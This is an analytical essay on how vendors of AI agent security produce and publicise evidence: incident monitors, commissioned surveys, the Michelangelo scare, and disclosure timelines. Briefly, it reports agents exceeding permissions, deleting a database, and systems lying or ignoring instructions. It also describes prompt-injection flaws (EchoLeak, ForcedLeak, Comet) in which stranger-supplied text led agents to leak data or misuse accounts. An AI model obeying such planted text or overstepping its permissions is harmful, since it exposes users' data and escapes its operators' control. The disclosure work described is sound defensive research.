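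PointGuard AI's *Meta’s AI Agent Misfire Spills Data Across the Workforce* is an entry in the security vendor's own incident tracker. It acknowledges that the data exposure happened when someone implemented the agent's solution, yet concludes that agents can "unintentionally bypass safeguards". PointGuard relied on articles by The Verge and Unite.ai. A buyer who found all three might mistake them for independent reports, although at least one retells another.

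### What the incident monitors count

The OECD's monitor collects and classifies news about AI automatically, so vendors' publicity can enter a public record. In April 2026 it logged a research announcement by Rubrik as an "AI hazard". The OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps as Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Outpaces* states that the article "does not report any actual harm or incident", but applies the label because the risks Rubrik described could plausibly lead to harm. The label may be correct, since the OECD's definition of a hazard covers circumstances as well as events. But the entry exists because a company published research, and a count of hazards would include it alongside cases in which an agent nearly did damage.

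The monitor treated an industry report similarly. The OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* repeats the statistic that 32% of organisations had suffered breaches involving APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. The explanation below the title says there was no specific AI incident, but a reader who saw only the title would think there had been many.

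A single entry can also include claims that don't apply to the incident. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) attributes the exposure to "Meta's OpenClaw and other AI agents", although Clayton had only compared the internal agent to OpenClaw. It also says that agents attacked company systems and stole data, apparently because the source article covered other cases too.

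In August 2026 the monitor recorded another organisation's monthly total as a single entry. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) summarised a finding by the Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK's AI Security Institute funds, that reports of AI systems escaping control, lying or ignoring instructions nearly doubled in July to over 300. If some of those events already had their own entries, the monitor has counted them twice, and it has counted all the others as one.

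The OECD marks the text as AI-generated and warns that it doesn't represent the organisation's official views. In a presentation, a vendor may quote the number of entries without repeating the warning.

Even if every entry is accurate, a count built on press coverage also changes with the share of incidents that journalists report. Suppose agents cause 1,000 incidents a year and journalists report 2% of them, so a monitor records 20. If agents become a fashionable subject and journalists report 6% the next year, the monitor records 60, although the number of incidents hasn't changed. Vendors can raise the reported share by publicising cases, and their announcements can add hazard entries with no particular incident behind them. A falling count would be just as hard to interpret, because editors may have lost interest in the subject.

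The AI Incident Database lists five press reports of the Replit deletion under one incident number, so it counts the deletion only once. This grouping can't correct for incidents that nobody reported or show how many agents worked properly.

### The Michelangelo virus

Antivirus companies and journalists produced a similar scare in 1992, with predictions that people could check on a fixed date. The Michelangelo virus spread on floppy disks and overwrote part of the hard disk of any infected PC started on 6 March. Interest grew in late January, after the computer maker Leading Edge admitted shipping up to 500 infected machines.

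John McAfee, whose company was the largest seller of antivirus software, supplied the most famous estimate of how many computers the Michelangelo virus had infected. *Michelangelo fiasco* (Rosenberger, 1992) followed the coverage day by day. On 29 January a news agency quoted McAfee as saying that about 6,000 sites had reported the virus the previous year, each with perhaps one or 100 infected machines. Even at 100 machines per site, the total would be 600,000. Two weeks later Reuters reported McAfee's estimate of five million, and by early March the Associated Press was stating that the virus lay dormant in an estimated five million PCs.

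In a later interview for Smith's *The Little Virus That Didn't*, McAfee said the press had reported only half of the estimate, and claimed to have told reporters "50,000 to 5 million, take your pick". Smith found that many articles mentioned McAfee's business only briefly or not at all.

Sellers weren't the only ones to exaggerate. Klaus Brunnstein, a virus expert at Hamburg University, put the share of infected PCs at 25% in the United States and 30% in Britain. Some sellers didn't exaggerate. Peter Tippett, who chaired an antivirus company, told the Associated Press that people were more likely to spill coffee on their keyboards than to get the virus.

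Very little happened on 6 March. AT&T, which had about 250,000 PCs, lost data on two. USA Today and the Associated Press tried to track the damage and found only a few thousand affected computers worldwide. That count included 2,400 that a newspaper had mistakenly reported at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, which had 400 machines infected with any virus and few with Michelangelo. McAfee counted calls from victims, guessed that they were 5% of the total, and produced a new estimate of 10,000, which implies about 500 calls.

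McAfee and several journalists argued that the warnings had prevented a disaster. Some people certainly removed the virus in time, and Symantec said that over 250,000 users had obtained its free removal program. But if millions of PCs had been infected, people who checked before 6 March should have found Michelangelo very often. IBM, which also made antivirus software, had been recording infections among several hundred thousand PCs, mostly at large companies. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) reported that people found another virus, Stoned, about three times as often as Michelangelo. The IBM researchers had estimated that random hardware failures would ruin about as many disks that day as Michelangelo would.

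Reports of all viruses in IBM's sample rose to record levels in the two weeks before 6 March, then fell for a few months. White and colleagues attributed the rise to more people checking for viruses, so that infections that might have been found in April were found in March. The counts looked like an epidemic followed by a recovery, but mostly the amount of checking had changed.

Sales clearly rose, though good figures are scarce. White and colleagues described queues around the block and shops that sold out of antivirus software. Parsons Technology, a software wholesaler, sold 50,000 antivirus programs in the two years before the scare, according to Smarter MSP. It sold 16% of them, or 8,000, in February 1992, over four times the average for the other months. Symantec's free program removed only Michelangelo, and a retailer offered a special edition of its full antivirus product for $4.99.

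The publicity didn't benefit everyone equally. McAfee called the scare terrible for business in the short term, because the company let people try its software before paying and non-paying users flooded it with calls. Martin Tibor, a data recovery consultant, repeatedly phoned journalists about the virus, partly to find work, and gained one client.

Customers also benefited somewhat, because the software they bought in a panic removed many other viruses. White and colleagues still thought people had spent vast sums on a threat much smaller than they had been led to believe.

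## When vendor research leads to real fixes

Control vendors also do original research on agents, and some of it has protected people who never bought their products. In 2025 security companies found serious flaws in agents sold by Microsoft and Salesforce, and a browser company found one in an agent sold by Perplexity. All three makers changed their products as a result.

### From private report to public fix

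Researchers who find a flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately to the maker and publish it once a fix is available or a deadline has passed. The private period keeps attackers from learning about the flaw while customers are still exposed, and the deadline, commonly 90 days, discourages the maker from ignoring the report. The maker tries to reproduce the flaw and then works on a fix, which careful researchers test before they publish. Many flaws also get a severity score from 0 to 10 and a number in a public catalogue called CVE, so that everyone can tell which flaw is meant.

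Aim Security, a startup that sells protection for AI systems, found EchoLeak, a flaw that let a crafted email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Aim's researchers spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft tried a fix in April but found related problems in May. Aim waited until Microsoft had finished the fix before publishing on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, thought five months was very long for such a fix, and said Microsoft's teams had needed time to understand a new kind of flaw.

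Customers had nothing to install because Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, where Copilot runs. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported a severity score of 9.3 and Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw. Microsoft is best placed to know whether anyone had, but it also had a reason to say nobody had, and customers can't search its servers to check.

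Severity scores are based on factors such as whether an attacker needs a password and how much data could leak, not on how often attacks happen. Scorers can also disagree. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, an entry in a vulnerability database, gives EchoLeak 7.5 (high) rather than 9.3 (critical). The 7.5 is based on an attacker being able to read data but not change it. Either way, Microsoft had already fixed the flaw when Aim published, so a customer who read about it in June faced little risk from EchoLeak itself.

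Noma Security, another control vendor, reported a similar flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce on 28 July 2025 and named it ForcedLeak. Text that a stranger entered in a sales enquiry form could lead the agent to send customer records outside the company. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, dates the main fix to 8 September, six weeks after the report. Salesforce stopped its agents from sending output to web addresses that a customer's administrators hadn't approved. This makes it harder for data to leave the company, although an agent can still obey a stranger's text. It is also the kind of fixed rule David C recommends.

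ForcedLeak required more work from customers than EchoLeak did. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reported that administrators had to list every outside address their agents needed or risk disruption to the service. The Hacker News (2025) passed on advice to search existing sales enquiries for suspicious entries, which suggests that nobody had ruled out earlier attacks. In its statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, Salesforce described the patches but did not say whether anyone had used the flaw. The severity score was 9.4, up from 9.1 according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Çelebi (2025) attributes the score to Noma, the company that found the flaw.

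Aim's broader warning has held up well. Gruss told Goldman in June that other agents, including Agentforce, might have the same weakness, and Noma reported ForcedLeak less than seven weeks later. In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed further flaws in Agentforce and in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), dated 4 June, describes a new flaw in Copilot itself in almost the same terms as the EchoLeak record. The fixes closed particular routes of attack, but the agents could still treat text from strangers as instructions.

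First fixes also tend to be incomplete. Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reported that Microsoft's January 2026 patch for the Copilot Studio flaw hadn't fully stopped data from leaking. A product's maker may sincerely believe its fix works, but the researchers who found the flaw can check by trying the attack again.

The title of the OECD monitor's entry *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) suggests actual thefts, but the entry's summary describes flaws that Capsule found and both makers patched. Some other entries in the monitor have the same mismatch between title and summary.

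### Why companies give research away

Aim Security spent months on EchoLeak, a flaw whose repair benefited every Copilot customer, including those who bought controls from Aim's competitors. Aim got publicity in return. It shared the story with Fortune in advance and launched a research division, Aim Labs, on the day it published the flaw. In its press release, Aim mentioned former Google leaders and veterans of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, and linked the team's research to the real-time protection it sells.

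Publishing a confirmed flaw is good advertising in a market where buyers can't judge quality. Few companies can find a serious flaw in Copilot and have Microsoft confirm it, so doing so is better evidence of expertise than simply claiming to employ experts. Some readers will ask the company for help, and skilled researchers may want to work there. If two researchers costing $20,000 a month each worked for three months, the research would cost $120,000, which a few new contracts could repay.

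EchoLeak is evidence that Aim's researchers are good at finding attacks, but much weaker evidence that Aim's product would block them. Showing that would require testing the product.

The search for publicity probably also affects which agents researchers examine. A flaw in Copilot can get into Fortune, while the same flaw in a little-known invoicing agent might get no press coverage, even if hundreds of companies rely on it. Counts of published flaws, like counts of reported incidents, therefore partly reflect how much attention a product gets.

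### When the finder is a competitor

Brave makes a web browser and was building an agent for it when its researchers examined Comet, Perplexity's competing browser. They found that text hidden on a web page could make Comet's agent misuse accounts in which the user was logged in. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, gave a dated record of what happened next:

- On 25 July 2025 Brave reported the flaw, and two days later Perplexity acknowledged it and made a first fix.
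- On 28 July Brave tested the fix, found it incomplete and sent more details.
- On 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed, and a week later Brave published its findings.
- After publication, Brave found that Perplexity still hadn't fully solved the problem, reported it again and added a note to the post.

Chaikin and Sahib gave no severity score and mentioned no known attacks on real users. They addressed their advice to browser makers and gave Comet's users no instructions.

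Brave had an obvious reason to publicise a flaw in the product of its competitor Perplexity, but this doesn't seem to have weakened the finding. Perplexity acknowledged the flaw and changed Comet, and Brave described its demonstration in enough detail for others to assess it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, found the result unsurprising. The rivalry may even have helped, because it gave Brave a reason to keep testing after Perplexity thought it had fixed the problem.

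Brave's post is less useful for comparing the two companies. Chaikin and Sahib say they examined several products, but they describe flaws only in Comet and published no equivalent test of Brave's own agent, which was still in development. A reader could easily conclude, without evidence, that Brave's agent would be safer. After Brave reported more browser flaws in October, Willison remained "deeply skeptical of the browser agents category as a whole", which would include the product Brave was building. He also couldn't tell from the October post whether the browsers' makers had fixed the new flaws.

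The timing in August is also debatable. Brave published 26 days after its first report, whereas Aim had waited about five months. Brave had tested the fix before publishing, but the fix was incomplete, so Comet's users were still exposed to this kind of attack when the details came out. A finder with no competing product might have waited longer, but that would also have delayed the warning to Comet's users.

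Brave also gave its competitors usable advice, such as asking the user before the agent sends an email and keeping the agent separate from ordinary browsing. Sahib says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas. If so, research that promoted Brave's browser also made Atlas safer.

### What buyers got from paid threat intelligence

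Security companies were selling research on attackers long before AI agents existed. This research, called threat intelligence, includes reports on hacking groups and lists of "indicators", such as web addresses and files that the groups use. Customers load the indicators into their systems to detect attacks. Licences generally forbid customers to share the data, so outsiders have difficulty assessing it.

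Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, got around this when one of the researchers became an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two leading threat intelligence providers. The intern compared the data there and shared only the combined results with the other researchers. The data, from 2013 to 2018, included 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators. The team also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid threat intelligence, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan.

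Both providers claimed to track the same 22 hacking groups. On average, only 2.5% to 4% of the indicators for those groups appeared in both providers' data, depending on the type of indicator. In a comparison that wasn't limited to these groups, the larger provider had 13% of the smaller one's indicators, and the smaller had 1.3% of the larger one's. When both listed an indicator, one provider listed it, on average, more than a month after the other. Bouwman and colleagues chose assumptions that would make the overlap look large, such as treating an indicator as valid for 360 days.

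If the smaller provider's indicators were a random sample of everything the attackers used, the larger provider, which had 13% of that sample, would have about 13% of the total. This estimate is rough, because the sample certainly wasn't random. The two providers probably monitored different customers' networks, which would reduce the overlap even if each covered its own customers well. Still, the figures don't support a claim that either provider saw nearly everything.

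Customers paid for the data anyway, and subscriptions from leading providers cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. All 14 interviewees valued context that helped them understand an alert, half mentioned coverage, and only three mentioned price. They mostly wanted information that didn't waste their analysts' time on false alarms. This is a sensible thing to pay for, but a shorter list can also miss more attacks, and a customer is unlikely to notice the missed ones.

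Few of the interviewees measured quality systematically, but one bank tested four providers by asking them about an attacker it had observed itself. One provider knew nothing, one was wrong and two were right. The bank repeated the test a few times before choosing the two that had been right. A company choosing agent controls could run a similar test using an incident it has already investigated.

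The study covered only two providers through one customer's subscriptions, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But it gives reason to be wary of judging commercial research by how useful it feels, because most of the interviewees, though experienced professionals, couldn't have known how much their providers missed.

Bouwman and colleagues also say that most providers release a small share of their reports for marketing, without the accompanying indicators. Readers can learn about an attack but don't get the data that would help them detect it. Aim's research on EchoLeak was more useful to the public because Microsoft's fix reached every Copilot customer.

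### Lists written by volunteers

Security professionals also share what they know through volunteer projects. *Helping hands*, by Bouwman and Le Pochat, studied a large community that exchanged threat data during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing detection systems already flagged 58.4% of the web domains on the community's blocklist but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19, so the blocklist added the most coverage for the new threat.

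The best-known shared list of security risks for agents is probably the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP, a non-profit software security organisation, released in December 2025. Volunteers wrote it, many of them employed by companies that sell agents or security controls. The first entry, "agent goal hijack", covers attacks that redirect an agent to an outsider's purpose, as in EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and the Comet flaw. Others cover misuse of an agent's tools and abuse of its access rights.

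A list like this is harder for one company to skew in favour of its own product, because contributors from competing companies can object. It also gives buyers and sellers common names for problems, and anyone can use it for free. Some of its advice, such as not giving an agent more autonomy than its task needs, runs against the contributors' commercial interests.

The list doesn't show how likely any of the ten risks is. It is also easy to use in product claims. A vendor that advertises coverage of all ten risks may have a feature for each one, but the buyer still doesn't know whether those features work.

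### What makes vendor research useful

Useful research names the affected product. EchoLeak was a flaw in Copilot, so companies that didn't use Copilot could ignore it, but a warning about "AI agents" would have given them nothing to check. For software that customers install, they also need the version number to see whether their copy has the flaw. Hosted agents usually have no version that a customer can look up, and EchoLeak's record in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, has only a dash in the version field. Reports on hosted agents therefore need to give the date of the fix so that readers can tell whether the flaw is still a danger.

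Other people also need a way to check the finding, which is difficult with a hosted agent because the original attack should stop working once the maker fixes the flaw. Confirmation from the maker is then often the best evidence, since the maker would usually prefer to deny the problem. A detailed public explanation also helps. *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral's case study of the flaw, came from George Washington University, which doesn't sell agent controls.

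Customers shouldn't have to buy the finder's product to get the fix. Salesforce Ben reported that Noma's advice on ForcedLeak began with turning on Salesforce's own protection and checking old sales enquiries. Noma also recommended detecting prompt injection, which is the sort of thing control vendors sell. That may be good general advice, but a customer could apply Salesforce's fix without it. In Aim's case, everyone got the Copilot fix for free, while the company offered its interim protections for other agents to its clients.

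Finally, the finder should state the limits of what it knows. Brave did this when it added the note that Perplexity's fix was still incomplete, even though the note made Brave's earlier test look less reliable. Gruss was less careful in telling Goldman that "every Fortune 500 I know is terrified of getting agents to production". Gruss didn't say how many companies that was, and companies that talk to a security vendor about agents are likely to be more worried than most.

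## How commissioned surveys produce high incident rates

Companies that sell controls for AI agents often pay for surveys about agent incidents. A percentage from several hundred executives is harder to dismiss than a vendor's own claim that every large company it knows is terrified of agents. In surveys from August 2025 to January 2026, the share of respondents reporting an incident with an AI agent ranged from about 20% to 88%. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in what the sponsors asked and whom they asked.

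### The questions behind the percentages

The highest figure, 88%, comes from Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents and APIs. The polling firm Opinion Matters surveyed 750 technology executives for Gravitee in December 2025. According to CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026), the question covered incidents that a company had "experienced or suspected".

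Token Security, which finds a company's agents and limits their access, paid for a survey that reported an incident rate of 65%. Token also helped write the questionnaire, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). The alliance, a non-profit that teaches security, collected and analysed the answers. It did the same for Zenity, another company that sells controls for agents, and reported an incident rate of 47% in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026).

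*The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (NeuralTrust, 2026) has the lowest figure, 19.5%, although NeuralTrust also sells agent security. IBM (2026) used a narrower definition in its annual data breach study, which the Ponemon Institute conducts and IBM sponsors and analyses. More than 20% of the organisations studied reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications.

| Survey | What the sponsor sells | Who answered | What counted | Share |
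|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | Management of agents and APIs | 750 technology executives at US and UK firms with at least 250 staff | "experienced or suspected an AI agent-related security or data privacy incident", past 12 months | 88% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | Discovery of agents and limits on their access | 418 IT and security professionals, online | At least one "AI agent-related" incident in the past year; the press release gives no definition | 65% |
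| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | Monitoring and governance of agents | 445 IT and security professionals, online | A security incident involving an agent in the past year; the press release gives no definition | 47% |
| NeuralTrust | Monitoring and protection of agents | 164 security and data leaders | "Has your organization experienced a security incident related to AI agents?" | 19.5% |
| IBM | Security software and services | 602 organisations, all of which had suffered a data breach | A breach targeting AI models or applications | Over 20% |

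Chance can't explain the spread in these results. If the samples were random, the usual margin of error would be about 2 percentage points for Gravitee and 6 for NeuralTrust. The alliance's two results are 18 points apart, with a margin of about 5 points each. Incidents may have become more common in the few months between them, but differences in the questions and respondents are at least as likely to explain the gap.

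Gravitee's question counts suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones. If an accounts agent sends a payment query to an unfamiliar address, and the security team investigates and finds that the address belongs to a supplier's new office, nothing has gone wrong, but an executive could still honestly answer yes. A company that investigates its alerts will also have more suspicions to report than one that ignores them.

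In March, Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) dropped the qualification and used the same survey to claim that over 90% of healthcare organisations had "experienced" an incident. It didn't report how many of the 750 respondents were healthcare executives.

In the Token survey, every respondent who had an incident, about 270 people, reported some material business impact. This is surprising, because at least a few incidents would probably have been caught in time. Perhaps respondents counted only incidents that had hurt them, in which case a 65% incident rate is alarming. Or the questionnaire may have offered a list of harms and discouraged people from answering "none". The Cloud Security Alliance also reported that 61% had data exposed, but didn't make clear whether this was 61% of all respondents or of those who had an incident. The second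 seems more likely, and would mean that about 40% of all respondents had data exposed.

A Cloud Security Alliance survey that Zenity paid for found that agents had exceeded their permissions at 53% of organisations, but Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, called such violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". He apparently counted every respondent except the 8% who said it never happened.

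NeuralTrust's low figure is flawed for a different reason: 46% of respondents hadn't started using agents, so it includes many companies that had no agents to cause an incident. About 32 respondents reported an incident. If all of them were among the roughly 89 whose companies had at least a pilot project, the rate for companies with agents was about 36%, nearly twice the published figure. The higher rate is more relevant to a company that already runs agents.

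Other parts of NeuralTrust's report contradict each other. The summary claims that 72% of organisations "have implemented or are scaling" agents, but the detailed results show 4% scaling them, 10% with agents in production and 40% running pilots, a total of 54%. The report also states that 68% of incidents involved prompt injection, but it labels the chart as the answers of 164 people, five times the number who had an incident. The 40% who the report says "estimate financial losses of $1–10 million" were guessing the losses from a hypothetical major incident.

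IBM's definition is narrower because it requires an attack, so an agent that deletes a database by mistake wouldn't count. But it also covers AI models and applications that aren't agents. All 602 organisations had suffered some kind of breach, so the share among companies in general is presumably lower. For example, if 30% of companies had a breach in a given year and 20% of those involved an attack on AI, the rate among all companies would be 6%.

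### How 750 answers became three million agents

Gravitee also announced that large American and British firms were running 3 million agents, with 1.5 million of them "at risk of going rogue". CSO Online explained the first number. The executives reported a mean of 36.9 agents per company, and Gravitee multiplied this by government estimates of the number of businesses with at least 250 employees, which were 77,000 in the United States and 8,250 in Britain:

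(77,000 + 8,250) × 36.9 ≈ 3.15 million

Each respondent therefore stands for about 114 companies. An executive who typed 5,000 instead of 50 would add more than 560,000 agents to the total. Gravitee's announcement doesn't include a median, which would help show whether a few very large answers dominate the result.

Respondents who answer honestly may still be wrong. Manish Jain of Info-Tech Research Group, commenting on the survey for CSO Online, said that many organisations don't know how many agents they have. In the Token survey, 82% of respondents had discovered an agent they hadn't known about, which supports his point. Gravitee itself says that companies have lost track of their agents, which is a reason to doubt the count that its other numbers depend on.

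Gravitee got from 3 million agents to 1.5 million by using the share that companies don't actively monitor and secure. That share is 47% in Gravitee's announcement, but CSO Online reports a mean of 53%. The two figures add up to 100%, so someone may have confused the monitored share with the unmonitored one. The 47% figure is likelier, because the unmonitored shares for five industries in Gravitee's March release are between 42% and 50%.

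Even an accurate percentage might give the wrong number of agents if it is an average across companies. Suppose one company has 10 agents and leaves 90% of them unmonitored, while another has 190 and leaves 10% unmonitored. The average of the two percentages is 50%, but only 28 of the 200 agents (14%) are unmonitored.

Gravitee also defines "going rogue" more broadly than the term suggests, as unintended or unwanted behaviour, "such as making incorrect decisions, exposing data, or triggering security breaches". Any agent built on a language model will sometimes make an incorrect decision, monitored or not. David Shipley, who runs a security training company, told CSO Online that "100% of AI agents have the potential to go rogue". If so, the 1.5 million figure is a useful count of unmonitored agents, but it doesn't separate dangerous agents from safe ones. Quinn's *1.5 Million Enterprise AI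 Agents At Risk of ‘Going Rogue’* went further and reported that many of the agents were already misbehaving.

Gravitee repeated its survey in mid-2026. *More AI agents now work in the US economy* (Gravitee, 2026) raised the total to 7.2 million agents and announced Gamma, a new product for governing them. *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns* (Mitchell, 2026) gave the total as 7,239,650 and described these as agents "counted by respondents". But there were again only 750 respondents, so each would have had to count more than 9,600 agents on average. The figure looks like an exact count but is almost certainly another extrapolation.

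### Why a larger sample doesn't help

Surveys of cybercrime had similar problems long before anyone sold AI agents. In 2011 Florêncio and Herley, in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, examined the surveys behind many estimates of what online crime costs. The two Microsoft researchers used a standard formula that splits a survey's total error into three parts:

x − f[r] = (x − y) + (y − r) + (r − f[r])

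Here x is the true average in the whole population, y is the average among the people contacted, r is the average among those who reply, and f[r] is the average of what they report. Sampling error (x − y) arises when the people contacted differ from the population. Non-response error (y − r) arises when those who reply differ from those who don't. Response error (r − f[r]) arises when people misremember, misunderstand the question or lie. The margin of error usually reported with a poll covers only random variation in who is contacted.

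Response error can be enormous when a survey estimates a sum of money. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of 200 million report their losses from identity theft. Each answer stands for 200,000 people, so one false claim of $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate. Other people's understatements are unlikely to cancel it, because nobody can report a loss below zero.

In its 2006 survey of about 5,000 people, the US Federal Trade Commission discarded two answers that would have raised its estimate of identity theft losses from $15.6 billion to about $53 billion. One of them claimed a loss of $999,999 from theft of intellectual property, which isn't identity theft. The Commission's estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion, close to what the 2006 estimate would have been with the two answers left in, so they may also include a few very large answers that nobody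 removed.

Estimates of cybercrime as a whole varied even more. Florêncio and Herley collected figures from a period of about two years, ranging from a Cisco fellow's $560 million to the $1 trillion that AT&T's chief security officer gave to a US Senate committee in 2009. They concluded that nobody should put any faith in the surveys, and advised readers to disregard any survey of losses that doesn't disclose its method or give a median alongside the mean.

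A single false answer can distort a total more than a percentage, because one answer among 750 can change a percentage by only 0.13 points, however extreme it is. But non-response and misunderstanding can still distort percentages.

Suppose a pollster contacts 1,000 firms, of which 100 (10%) have had an agent incident. The subject interests the affected firms more, so half of them reply, compared with a tenth of the rest. The pollster gets 50 replies from affected firms and 90 from unaffected ones, so the survey shows an incident rate of 36% (50 out of 140), although everyone told the truth. If a fifth of the 90 unaffected respondents instead report an ordinary error, such as a misfiled invoice, as a "suspected" incident, that adds 18 firms and raises the rate to 49% (68 out of 140).

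In the formula, the sampling error is zero because the firms contacted were perfectly representative. Non-response adds about 26 percentage points and misunderstanding adds about 13. Contacting 10,000 firms would produce ten times as many replies, but the result would still be 49%.

This bias has probably inflated the results of real surveys. Florêncio and Herley found that a 2007 Gartner survey put the share of people who fell for phishing about ten times higher than estimates from other methods, and thought victims had been more likely to respond. Outsiders can't check whether the same thing happened in the agent surveys, because neither NeuralTrust's report nor the press releases from Gravitee and the Cloud Security Alliance give the number of people invited. The surveys could also undercount incidents, since an executive whose company is hiding an incident may not respond, and a company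 that doesn't know about all its agents won't know about all its incidents.

The biases in this example wouldn't turn a real rate of 10% into Gravitee's 88%. That would require about four in five of the unaffected respondents to report a suspected incident. Either real incidents were much more common than 10%, or most executives understood the question very broadly.

Even if the 88% figure is accurate, it could also mislead a buyer, because it applies to whole companies rather than single agents. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance per year of doing something that looks like an incident. If the agents fail independently, a company with 37 of them has an 85% chance of at least one such event per year (1 − 0.95³⁷), while a company that runs only the accounts agent has a 5% chance. In the earlier calculation, a $30,000 control was worth buying only if the yearly chance of a $1 million incident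 was above 6%, and most suspected incidents cost far less than $1 million.

### The 80% ransomware figure

A company can also produce a high percentage without surveying anyone. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*, an April 2025 working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues claimed to have analysed 2,811 attacks and linked 80.83% of them to criminals who use AI. The paper concerns attackers' use of AI, not companies' own agents, but it includes enough of the data for readers to see how they reached the percentage.

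The paper lists eight criminal groups that it describes as AI-enabled, with the number of attacks by each. Together they account for all the attacks that it counts as AI-enabled:

815 + 548 + 314 + 189 + 155 + 93 + 84 + 74 = 2,272

Siegel and colleagues labelled a group as a user of AI and then counted all its attacks, whether or not each one involved AI. A gang that used a chatbot once to improve the English in a ransom note would have had all its attacks counted. If the eight groups had used AI in a tenth of their attacks, the correct count would have been about 227.

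The total of 2,811 is just as odd, because it exactly matches the 2024 attacks by the ten groups in a later table. Those ten are the original eight plus Play, with 340 attacks, and Medusa, with 199. The well-known percentage is therefore the eight groups' share of attacks by these ten. It can't be a share of all ransomware attacks, because the total leaves out every other group. The table's heading also describes all ten groups as associated with AI, and by that standard the share would have been 100%.

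The evidence for the labels was also thin in places. For Akira, which accounts for 314 of the attacks, the paper cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". This is a forecast for 2025, but the attacks took place in 2024. The main text attributes the attacks to groups "utilizing AI", while the executive summary makes the stronger claim that AI "drives" 80% of them. SecureWorld's *When Ransomware Meets AI* then described AI to security professionals as "today's norm in ransomware attacks".

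Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tracks many of the groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". In posts quoted in TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), Beaumont said that the claim that the groups used AI was untrue and that the paper offered no evidence for it. Beaumont also objected that the paper described Emotet, malware that had disappeared years before, as AI-driven. Another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, reported laughing at the title and even harder at the method. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont as saying that the firms called in after attacks mostly find stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. Beaumont is describing professional experience and gives no count of attacks, but the paper's arithmetic is flawed whether or not the groups used AI.

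Two of the paper's four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk, and one of them had cofounded it. Techzine reported that Safe Security was funding the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on the company's board. The paper's advice to defenders includes automated, AI-driven risk measurement, for which it cites a post on Safe Security's blog. Readers could find the two authors' employer on the title page, but the MIT name made the figure seem independent.

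After the criticism, MIT Sloan replaced the paper with a notice that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews" and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. Michael Siegel, who directs the school's cybersecurity research, promised an updated version and said the main points were that criminals' use of AI is increasing, that somebody should find a way to measure it, and that companies can prepare. Those points are reasonable, but they don't depend on the 80% figure.

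IBM has since reported that one in four malicious breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 were AI-enabled, mostly through faked voices or video and AI-assisted malware. This figure isn't directly comparable, because it covers more than ransomware and depends on whether victims could tell that AI was involved, but it at least counts breaches instead of assigning every attack by a gang to AI. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* misreported IBM's cost findings, giving $6 million as the average for all breaches. IBM's average was $6 million for AI-enabled breaches and $4.99 million for all breaches.

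### What commissioned surveys can still show

Respondents are more reliable about what their company does than about how often something has gone wrong. A security manager probably knows whether there is a formal procedure for retiring old agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that only 21% of respondents in the Token survey had one, a figure that doesn't depend on how they define an incident. The sample may still be unrepresentative, but a manager whose company has no such procedure could take the finding as a reason to consider one.

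Questions about confidence are less useful. In the same survey, 68% of respondents said they were highly confident that they could see all or nearly all of their agents' activity, yet 82% had found unknown agents in the past year. At least half of respondents therefore gave both answers. Some of them may have been confident because they had just searched for unknown agents and found them.

Survey results that don't help the sponsor deserve more trust. NeuralTrust would have gained from a high incident rate, but it reported that 80.5% of respondents had had no incident. Token sells tighter control over agents, but its survey found that only 13% of organisations let agents run fully autonomously, while 53% had people review the riskier actions. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) traced many attacks on AI to familiar weaknesses, such as compromised APIs and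 badly configured cloud services. Companies can fix many of these with security tools they already have, though IBM also sells such tools.

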